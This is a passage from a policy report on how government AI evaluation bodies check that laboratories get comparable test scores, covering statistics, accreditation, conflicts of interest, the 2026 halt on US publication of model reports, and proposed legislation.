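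Most governments would probably do best with a center that is responsible for the timetable, the methods, the agreements with developers and the final report, and that borrows specialists for work requiring classified knowledge. TRAINS looked much like that in March 2026, but it had no way to make the other agencies contribute. The June order addressed this for cyber operations by putting one of those agencies in charge. For the other subjects, Congress could try a cheaper remedy by giving the center another $1 million a year to reimburse agencies for their experts' time. That would pay for about three full-time specialists, and agencies would find it harder to recall staff whose time was being reimbursed.

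## Checking that different laboratories get comparable results

Competent public bodies can get different scores when they test the same model. A ministry that gets 62% from one laboratory and 49% from another needs to know whether the gap comes from chance, a mistake or a difference in method. In other fields, laboratories find out through an interlaboratory comparison, in which each runs the same test on the same thing. AI evaluation bodies have run several joint exercises since 2024. In some tests, small details of the set-up changed scores by 5 to 10 percentage points, while some settings the evaluators expected to matter made little difference.

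### How the set-up changes a score

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but it scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the US one.

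The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on how much the model could write. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if it reaches the limit before giving the answer, or if the program looks for the answer in the wrong place. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

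On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US institute wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7%. Singapore's gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5%, and the UK's gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3%. All three scores are valid, but the American one is closer to what a determined user could get from the model, and the British one to what a casual user would get. The network suggested reporting the range of scores across several prompts, which seems better than arguing about which prompt is correct.

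A later exercise changed one setting at a time. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open-weight models 119 hacking tasks, usually with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that most settings had surprisingly little effect:

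- **Prompts.** Two alternative prompts made no significant difference overall.
- **Tools.** Removing one tool lowered scores only slightly, because the models found ways around it. Without the Python tool, for example, they could run Python from the command line. But this took many more tokens, so removing a tool would probably do more harm under a tight token limit.
- **Token limit.** Doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The models had reached the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens, so a limit well below that would have lowered their scores.
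- **Temperature.** Raising this setting, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and had little effect on the other. On the easier set of tasks, the first model's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

The way evaluators count repeated attempts can have a much larger effect, as in the earlier example of five attempts. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the easier tasks, and the other model did so for 57%.

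Faults in the test environment also lowered scores. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar faults, such as missing files and timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but a laboratory that repaired the tasks first would probably get higher scores.

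A developer may update a closed model between two laboratories' tests without changing its name. Open-weight models avoid this problem, so they are better for comparing laboratories.

### Who grades the answers

Laboratories can report different scores for identical transcripts if they grade them differently. The network's second exercise tested this in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as crime and private information. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model judge whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the languages then checked its judgments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six languages. Japanese had the highest rate, at 18.9%.

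Japan's institute checked 400 answers from one model on one set of prompts. The judge accepted 359 of them (90%) and people accepted 319 (80%). The judge missed 40 of the 81 answers that people found unacceptable. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Two laboratories could therefore differ by 10 points on this test, even if they ran the model the same way, because one used the judge and the other used people.

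Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Korea's institute found significant disagreements among four reviewers, and reviewers sometimes changed their own verdicts when they looked again. The French and English graders also disagreed about whether two similar answers gave enough detail to be useful to a wrongdoer. An agent's record is harder to grade than a single answer. In the part of the third exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the verdicts of the better of two judge models differed from human verdicts on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language.

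These exercises are weaker evidence of whether laboratories agree, because one institute usually ran the model for everyone. In the second exercise, Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems, but the UK ran all the hacking tests. The institutes had agreed on the hacking prompts beforehand, which saved time on reconciling results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Agreeing on everything in advance makes results easier to compare, but makes it harder to tell what would happen if each laboratory worked alone.

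### Two versions of one test in 2026

South Korea and Singapore ran a better comparison. Each institute wrote six scenarios in which an AI agent does an ordinary job, such as handling a refund, without leaking private data. Each then built its own system and ran all 12 scenarios ten times with each of three models. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely:

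| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within 5 points of each other, which is encouraging for two systems built separately. The sixth pair, Model B on Singapore's scenarios, has a gap of 23 points. Almost all of Model B's runs there were safe in both systems, so the gap comes from how often it did the job correctly. The systems differed in several ways, including the tools, the limits on a run and how the agent spoke to a simulated user, so the institutes would have to move one part at a time from one system to the other to find the cause.

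Part of the remaining difference arises because Singapore's scores exclude runs that reached its limit of 60 steps. On the Korean scenarios, this removed 17 of its 180 runs. Counting them as failures would change Singapore's results to 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within 2 points of South Korea's.

The ranking of the models also depended on the system. On the Korean scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's system, while Model A did in South Korea's. A government could therefore have chosen a different model depending on which institute it asked. Both institutes used the same model as judge, so comparing their results would not reveal any mistakes it made consistently.

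### Joint evaluations by the UK and the US

UK AISI and the US center have also evaluated models together. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the o1 evaluation on December 18, according to the AI Security Institute. In July 2026 they tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release.

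*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

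Another laboratory might not reproduce that single success. If the model's true success rate is 10%, a laboratory making ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes. One laboratory could then tell its minister that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself, while the other reported that the model had failed every time.

The two bodies published one set of scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have got the same numbers separately. A single report is quicker and easier for ministers to use, but with it the bodies lose one of the main benefits of having two laboratories, which is being able to compare their results. If both ran even ten of the 41 tasks independently, they would have a good chance of noticing a serious error, such as a badly configured model.

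### An invented comparison of three laboratories

Suppose laboratories X, Y and Z each run the same 200 questions once on the same model. X gets 124 right (62%), Y gets 131 (65.5%) and Z gets 98 (49%). The usual formula gives standard errors of 3.4, 3.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

Metrologists often double the standard error to get the expanded uncertainty, $U$, a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Here $U$ is 6.9, 6.7 and 7.1 points. They then compare two results, $x_1$ and $x_2$, using the $E_n$ number:

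$$E_n=\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt{U_1^2+U_2^2}}$$

A value of 1 or less counts as agreement. For X and Y, $E_n$ is 3.5/9.6, or about 0.36, so their results agree. For X and Z, it is 13/9.85, or about 1.32, so something other than chance probably explains the difference. It is not possible to tell from $E_n$ which laboratory is right, since Z might be the only one that noticed the model cheating.

The 2024 exercise looks less reassuring under the same formula, if its published margins are standard errors. On the maths test, the UK got 94.8% and the US got 96.4%, which gives an $E_n$ of about 1.0. That is right at the limit, even after the teams had corrected their code. On the reading test, where the teams used different prompts, $E_n$ is about 9.4.

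However, this calculation is too forgiving when laboratories use the same questions. The standard error of 3.4 points allows for the luck of drawing an easy or hard set of questions, but X and Y had the same set, so that luck affects both scores. A paired analysis removes it by looking only at the questions on which the two laboratories got different results. If Y passed $b$ questions that X failed, X passed $c$ that Y failed, and there were $n$ questions in total, the standard error of the gap is

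$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

If Y passed eight questions that X failed, and X passed one that Y failed, the standard error is 1.5 points. Twice that is 3.0, which is less than the gap of 3.5, so the laboratories probably do differ. If the numbers were 20 and 13 instead, the standard error would be 2.9 points and chance could easily explain the gap. The total scores are the same in both cases, so laboratories need to exchange their results for each question to tell them apart.

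X and Z should start with the checks that require no new runs:

1. Compare the exact model version, the company hosting it and the precision of its weights.
2. Have Z grade X's transcripts. If Z also gets about 62%, grading is not the cause. They should also confirm that they count repeated attempts in the same way.
3. Count the runs that reached a token or time limit, and check whether each laboratory treated them as failures or left them out.
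4. Look through the logs for missing files, broken tools and other faults.
5. Exchange prompts and examples, and run a few questions again.
6. Try the same temperature and other settings that control randomness.

For example, they might find that Z reached its token limit on 30 of the 102 questions it failed, and that X passed 24 of those 30. If a higher limit let Z pass the same 24, its score would rise to 61%, closing almost all of the gap.

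### Why NIST wants evaluators to state a statistical model

The paired analysis covers only 200 particular questions, but a ministry usually wants to know how the model would do on a much wider range of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set they represent. Evaluators often report one percentage without specifying which they mean.

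The percentage may be the same for both, but the uncertainty is different. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be how much the model's results vary between attempts at the same question, and $\sigma_b^2$ how much its pass rate varies between questions. With $n$ questions and $k$ attempts at each, the standard errors are roughly

$$\text{benchmark: }\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}\qquad\text{generalized: }\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}$$

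Suppose that for laboratory X, $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.08 and $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.156. With one attempt per question, the standard errors are 2.0 and 3.4 points. Five attempts per question would reduce the first to 0.9 points but the second only to 2.9, because repeating the same questions provides no information about new ones. Extra attempts are therefore a good way to check whether two laboratories agree, but they help little with the ministry's wider question, which requires more test questions.

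Confusing a model's performance on a fixed test with its likely performance on similar questions can lead to wrong decisions. Two models may differ clearly on the test while the evidence is too weak to say which would do better on other questions of the same kind. NIST's *New Report* notes that this happened with some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

NIST also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and uses both to predict the chance of a correct answer. NIST tried this method on results from 22 models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower ranges of uncertainty than simpler methods, and could help identify faulty questions. It can also separate inconsistency from difficulty. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning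 tasks, but their answers to any given question were more consistent in one set.

The method requires more assumptions, and two laboratories that made different ones could report different uncertainties from the same data. This is a good reason for evaluators to state their statistical model, so that others can check the assumptions or repeat the analysis. A small body without a statistician can still use the simple average and its usual standard error, which NIST considers valid for generalized accuracy. Evaluators comparing laboratories could also usefully add a term for the laboratory to the model, to estimate how much of the variation comes from who ran the test.

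### Accreditation and proficiency testing

Accreditation is an assessment of whether a laboratory is competent to produce results, rather than a comparison of the results themselves. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories, assessors check that staff are trained, that methods suit their purpose, that records would let someone repeat a test, and that the laboratory is impartial and evaluates the uncertainty in its results. They usually watch staff at work and return periodically. Accreditation covers only the tests listed in its scope, so a laboratory accredited only to test speech recognition could not claim to be accredited for hacking tests.

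ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisations that run proficiency tests, which are interlaboratory comparisons used to judge how well laboratories perform. For AI, a round might work like this:

1. The organiser chooses an open-weight model and writes 200 private questions.
2. It works out a reference score, for example by having an expert laboratory run the test many times.
3. Each participant runs the test without consulting the others and reports a score with its uncertainty.
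4. The organiser calculates each participant's $E_n$ against the reference score.
5. Participants with a value above 1 look for the cause, and the organiser retires the questions.

The network's exercises were instead meant to improve methods. In 2024 the teams met weekly and debugged their code together, which suited that purpose but would defeat the point of a proficiency test. NIST's AITE programme is nearly the reverse of a proficiency test, since it holds the laboratory constant and compares many models on hidden data.

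National bodies such as UKAS in Britain, Cofrac in France and NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) in the United States accredit laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025. NVLAP has accredited laboratories to test biometric systems, such as face recognition, so the system already covers some AI testing. It is unclear whether any of these bodies had accredited a laboratory to test the most capable general-purpose models by December 2026, or whether anyone was running an accredited proficiency test for such testing. A government hiring a laboratory that calls itself accredited should ask for the scope of its accreditation and check that it lists the test the government wants.

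### Whether to accredit now or wait

The best argument for starting accreditation now is that many of the problems in the joint exercises were ordinary quality failures, such as a misnamed file, a program that misread answers or an unrecorded token limit. Accreditation would require good records and internal checks, which should catch such errors and would remain useful even if every current test became obsolete. It would also help small evaluation bodies that cannot inspect every supplier closely, although they would still need to check each test they buy.

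Accreditation cannot make laboratories agree when the field has no settled method. Singapore and South Korea planned their scenarios together and documented their systems carefully, yet got 58% and 35% for the same model on the same tasks. Two accredited laboratories could differ as much, and a minister might trust both results too much because the laboratories were accredited. Assessors would also need to understand AI evaluation, and people with that knowledge are already scarce. Fees and paperwork would be hardest on the small specialist firms that do much of the best work.

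Accreditation bodies can reduce the risk of freezing immature methods by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within set limits without applying again each time. But assessors still need a way to judge whether a new method works, and they still have little to compare it against for agent evaluations and uplift studies.

It would make most sense to begin with proficiency tests, and to accredit laboratories only for simple automated tests with fixed questions and clear answers. AI 800-2 and the network's guide already describe much of the procedure for such automated tests. A round of proficiency testing would be cheap for participants. With 200 questions and five attempts at each, it would cost a laboratory about $2,400 in computing, plus staff time, based on the earlier estimate of $12,000 for 5,000 one-hour runs on rented chips.

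The organiser should not be too strict at first. If ten competent laboratories took part and each had a 5% chance of an $E_n$ above 1, there would be a 40% chance that at least one exceeded the limit by bad luck. A laboratory that fails once should have to explain the result, and should lose its accreditation only if it keeps failing or cannot fix the cause. Accreditation for agent tests could follow once several laboratories had built their own versions of a test and got similar scores in two or three rounds. Uplift studies should probably wait longer, since few bodies could afford to repeat one to check a laboratory.

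## Conflicts of interest, publication and oversight

Developers, outside evaluators, officials and ministers all have chances to change a result or keep it from the people who need it, which would make it of little use even if several laboratories could reproduce it. In the best-documented case of interference so far, Trump administration officials reportedly told the US center in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The center has since published several assessments of Chinese models, but apparently none devoted to an American one. Conflict-of-interest rules in the United States and the United Kingdom would not have prevented that instruction, because they mostly concern individuals and purchases.

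### Who can change or withhold a result

Suppose an evaluation body finds that a new model passes 62 of the 100 hypothetical programs, a score high enough to worry a minister. The table shows what each party could do to the result.

| Party | What it could do | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supply a weaker version of the model, or refuse access | The body, if it later tests the public version |
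| Outside evaluator | Leave out some runs, or grade them generously | The body, if it gets the full logs |
| Evaluation body | Delay the report or soften its wording | Its own staff and perhaps the developer |
| Minister or White House | Forbid publication | Officials, and the public if one of them talks |
| Legislature | Fail to ask for the result, or cut the body's budget | Anyone who follows its proceedings |

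Interference is generally harder to detect when it comes from higher up the chain of command. A body's engineers can check a contractor's logs, but outsiders have no similar record of a minister's instructions. They learned about the June order because unnamed people told a newspaper.

A government can also ignore a result. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, describes how the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, with export controls. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a dispute among senior officials and business leaders, and the tests appear to have had little influence on it.

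Evaluation findings can also reach the public through the safety documents that developers publish when they release a model, but developers control what those documents include. Transformer found that the documents for Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US center. The documents do not show whether the center found none or reported some in confidence.

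### The rules on conflicts of interest

US criminal law forbids federal employees to work on a specific matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child or current employer, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The same ban applies when the matter affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Separate ethics rules usually bar them from matters involving a company they worked for in the past year. The criminal law also covers specialists borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so a virologist on loan from a university should not help decide whether that university gets a contract.

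These rules allow a lot of movement between government and industry. An evaluator can leave to join a developer whose model they tested, although they can never represent that developer before the government on a case they handled. In Britain, civil servants have to declare conflicting interests, and for up to two years after leaving they may need permission to take a new job.

US rules are stricter for contractors in one respect. Federal buyers must address cases in which a firm's other business could bias its judgement, or in which a firm would write the specification for a contract and then bid for it. These rules apply only to purchases, so they do not cover the unpaid cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) through which the US center gets much of its outside help.

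Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires public buyers to look for conflicts of interest among the people who influence a purchase, and to prepare a conflicts assessment before they advertise the contract. In the notice for NPL's £10.5 million contract, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said it had prepared this assessment but gave no details. The public therefore can't tell from the notice whether the assessment found nothing or found a serious conflict that the department then dealt with.

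Rules on gifts to individuals are much stricter than rules on gifts to institutions. A US official generally cannot accept anything worth more than $20 from a company that deals with their agency, but under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) the company can provide a federal laboratory with staff, equipment or money for the joint work. The rules may therefore bar an official from accepting a free lunch but allow the laboratory to accept $1 million of computing, which is far more likely to affect what the laboratory can test.

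### Conflicts in practice

AI developers already contribute to the tests. OpenAI developed two of the nine capability benchmarks in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths questions, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI disclosed that it used the prompt, and doing so was reasonable because the aim was to measure the model at its best.

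There is no sign that OpenAI's tests favoured OpenAI. On OpenAI's software test, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On the center's private software test, GPT-5.5 led with 78.0%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The choice of test can therefore decide which company looks better, even if nobody designs a test unfairly, so a developer that helps to choose the tests has a reason to argue for the one that suits it.

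The center's private test was also a useful check on Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 did much worse on the test than the older Opus 4.6. This is a good argument for having the evaluation body write at least one test in each important field itself and keep it secret from all developers.

Evaluators paid by both sides, such as SecureBio, are harder to avoid. No public evidence suggests that SecureBio's income from developers has changed a result. But a firm that got a third of its income from one developer could lose that income by reporting a dangerous weakness in the developer's model.

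The body can reduce this risk by regrading some of the work. If a contractor changed the results on five of the 100 programs, checking a random 20 records would have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the changes. Checking 40 would raise the chance to 93% and take about 13 hours, at 20 minutes a record. Regrading would not reveal a test that the firm had made too easy, so someone without ties to the developer also has to review the design.

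Some of the US center's staff used to work for the companies it tests. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led alignment work at OpenAI, and Collin Burns, the director appointed in April 2026, was a researcher at Anthropic. Most staff can practically manage the conflict by staying out of work on a former employer for a year. That is harder for Burns as director, because Anthropic is one of only a few leading developers and many of the center's most important decisions involve its models.

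UK AISI has accepted help from industry for research. Its Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and Anthropic was one of its original backers. The institute reported that the project made its first 60 grants in February 2026, when new partners brought its funding to £27 million. The money goes to outside researchers, so the people who test Anthropic's models do not depend on it for their salaries. Still, UK AISI's managers might hesitate to publish a harsh report on those models just before asking the company to renew its support.

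Formal partnerships can also blur the roles of evaluator and developer. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with the US center and UK AISI to advance the science of evaluation, partly through joint work on testing Microsoft's models. Microsoft knows its models best, and its engineers can quickly tell an evaluator that a test is misconfigured. But the evaluation body should decide what counts as a pass before Microsoft sees any scores.

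The usual reply to these concerns, that nobody else has the expertise, is largely true. Only a few specialist firms can write a good test of hacking or virology, and most people with relevant experience have worked for a developer or been paid by one. A body that excluded all of them would produce worse tests. The shortage justifies using their knowledge, but not letting a developer see the questions kept for the final score or letting a firm grade its largest customer's model. It is much easier to find someone else to hold the questions and do the grading.

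### The House letter of December 2023

On December 14, 2023, weeks after the US institute was announced, six members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST's director, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they were worried the institute might fund outside organisations whose research was not transparent.

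The letter did not name the organisations. A news report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified one of them as RAND, citing an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. In a footnote, the letter gave a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not been academically peer reviewed. The members wanted NIST to hold recipients of its AI safety funding to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

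A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was looking at options for a competitive process and had made no decisions, according to another copy of the article, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). The spokesperson did not say whether NIST had told committee staff about RAND at a November 2 briefing.

The members had a good point about choosing a recipient before anyone else could apply. Their point about peer review was weaker, because academic review often takes months and a test of a new model may be out of date by then. It would be quicker to have two independent specialists review the design before the work starts and have the evaluator publish the method afterwards.

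NIST's answer dealt only with the competition. There seems to be little public record of NIST holding a competition for the 2023 awards. By March 2026, the US center had unpaid agreements with evaluators including RAND, and NIST had published a list of them but apparently not the terms. The committee had asked about grants, but its concern about transparency applies at least as well to unpaid agreements.

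### What stopped in June 2026

The Wall Street Journal first reported the publication halt on June 9, a week after President Trump signed his executive order on advanced AI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources said that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order. The center would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

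Accounts differ on what the order covered. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described it as applying to public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. That would leave the center free to publish its methods, and perhaps its reports on weaker models. The order does not seem to be public.

On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the center for exposing security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA was essential for assessing security risks, but asked the administration to let the center work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

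Three weeks later, on July 17, the center released its assessment of GLM-5.2. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, as a comparison with NIST's lists and pages shows:

| Kind of publication | Before the reported order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on US models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both in late 2024 with UK AISI | None found |
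| Reports on Chinese models | DeepSeek (September 2025), Kimi K2 Thinking (tested in November 2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (July 2026), GLM-5.3 (after its release in August) |
| Methods and guidance | Drafts and reports such as AI 800-2 and 800-3 | Practices for handling incidents, and the draft on uplift |

If the order covered Chinese models at all, that part of the pause lasted less than six weeks. The center then published at least as often as before, including two reports within a week in July. NIST as a whole also continued its work on methods, and in August it released the draft framework described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

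The order seems to have ruled out new public reports on American models. This is difficult to prove from the published record, because the center had apparently not released one since December 2024, 18 months before the order. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, so it was already keeping nearly all of that work private. The order may have blocked reports the center was about to publish, or it may have made the center's usual practice mandatory.

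According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The center had released two reports on Chinese models in July, so Congress was probably asking about other models.

The center still names American models in some publications. The full GLM-5.2 report gives scores for several for comparison, including 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5 on a test of turning software flaws into attacks. The Kimi K3 page, published by UK AISI and CAISI six days later, mostly refers in its text to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Two publications are too few to show a change of policy, but the second gives much less information about how individual American models performed.

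### The case for secrecy

The reported reason for the halt was concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. From a detailed report, a criminal could learn which model to use and which safeguards were weak, and a foreign government could learn how far American models had advanced. Confidentiality may also make developers more willing to cooperate, and the US center depends on their consent.

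These are good reasons for withholding some details, at least until a developer has fixed the problem, but they are less convincing for withholding every result. UK AISI published its tests of how well Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could hack in April and May 2026, so withholding American results would hide little about those models from an attacker. The center itself then published scores for both models in its July report. If the administration aimed to conceal what leading American models could do, it did not apply the policy consistently.

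Selectively withholding results can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose the center tests ten American models and finds serious problems in four. If officials withhold three of those four reports, the public sees seven reports, only one of which describes a serious problem, and the apparent share of models with serious problems falls from 40% to 14%. Publishing mainly on foreign models could have a similar effect, because readers would hear a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese models and little about those of the models they use.

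The government's testing rules are also largely secret. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

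Keeping the classified tests secret is easy to defend, because developers could train their models on leaked questions. There is a weaker case for keeping secret the rules on who takes part, how long testing lasts and who receives the results, since participating developers presumably know those rules already.

### Who controls the US center

The White House began intervening in the center's leadership before the publication halt. In April 2026 it removed Burns after four days as director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. The government could instead have asked Burns to stay out of decisions about the company for a year, although that would have been awkward. By removing a director over a former employer, the White House showed staff that a political dispute can end their careers.

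The government confirmed on July 20 that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The government gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*), so there is no good basis for linking the resignation to the halt. As of November, the center still had only an acting director.

The reporting lines changed too. Reuters relayed an October report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center about six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross already had a role there when the order to stop publishing came. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally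 to a White House office.

Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. ABC News quoted Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS, who hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The critics' concern has some basis, since the White House has reportedly stopped reports and removed a director, though there is no public evidence that it has altered a score.

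Supporters of the arrangement say it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who blamed poor coordination for the planned move also wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The center had tested the model but apparently had little say in the decision to block Mythos and Fable, which supports this argument. UK AISI is also close to its government. In July 2026 its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute continued to publish tests of American models.

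That suggests closeness to politicians is manageable if the people who advise them cannot also control the evidence. One official could take the center's results to the White House while a different person at NIST decided what to publish. The present arrangement seems to combine the two jobs. It is also informal, so if a report disappeared, Congress would not know whether to ask Lutnick, Cairncross, Kratsios or NIST's director.

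### Writing the center into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give the US center the statutory basis it lacks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, was among the first co-sponsors (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). Both had signed the 2023 letter about NIST's research awards.

A week later, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send the bill to the full House, after adopting Obernolte's revised text and amendments from Foushee and Bill Foster, another Democrat. Members offered and withdrew two other amendments, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records no action after the committee's June 25 vote. As of early December, there was no sign that the full House had voted on the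 bill, which will expire in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. At the Institute for Progress's rates, that would pay for about 44 people. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more, but a budget rule stopped members from exceeding that amount. An authorisation only sets a limit, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

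A statute would make the center harder to close and help it hire, because applicants could expect it to still exist in two years. It would do less to protect the center's results, because the provisions that Roll Call and Transformer describe would neither require the center to publish anything nor stop the White House from removing its director. A short clause requiring a public summary of every evaluation would probably protect the center's independence more than another $10 million.

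The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. Some members have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. One argument for leaving Commerce is that its main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that an American product is dangerous. But the War Department buys AI and the Energy Department has a computing agreement with AI companies, so the center would face a different conflict of interest in either department.

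A larger proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the center and put it in charge of private auditors. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks, and licensed auditors would check that they complied, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Because each developer would hire its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to please the developer. The center could counter this by assigning auditors itself, or by having a second firm recheck a few audits each year. The draft would not make developers follow their auditors' recommendations, and a dispute over its limits on state AI laws has made it unlikely to pass this Congress.

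### Rules on publication

A fixed publication rule would address the June problem most directly. It could require the center to list every completed evaluation within 30 days of the model's release and publish the method, score and uncertainty within 90 days. A developer would have two weeks to point out factual errors and request redactions, but could not veto the report. The same rule would help UK AISI, which is part of a ministry, because a minister could order it to stop publishing too.

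The redactions should be narrow. In a report on the 100 programs, the body could publish the score of 62% and describe the kinds of flaws involved, but keep the programs secret so that it could reuse them. If eight of the programs contained flaws like those in real software that the owner had not yet fixed, the body could withhold the details of those flaws for six months. The report would state how much was missing, why, and who ordered the redactions.

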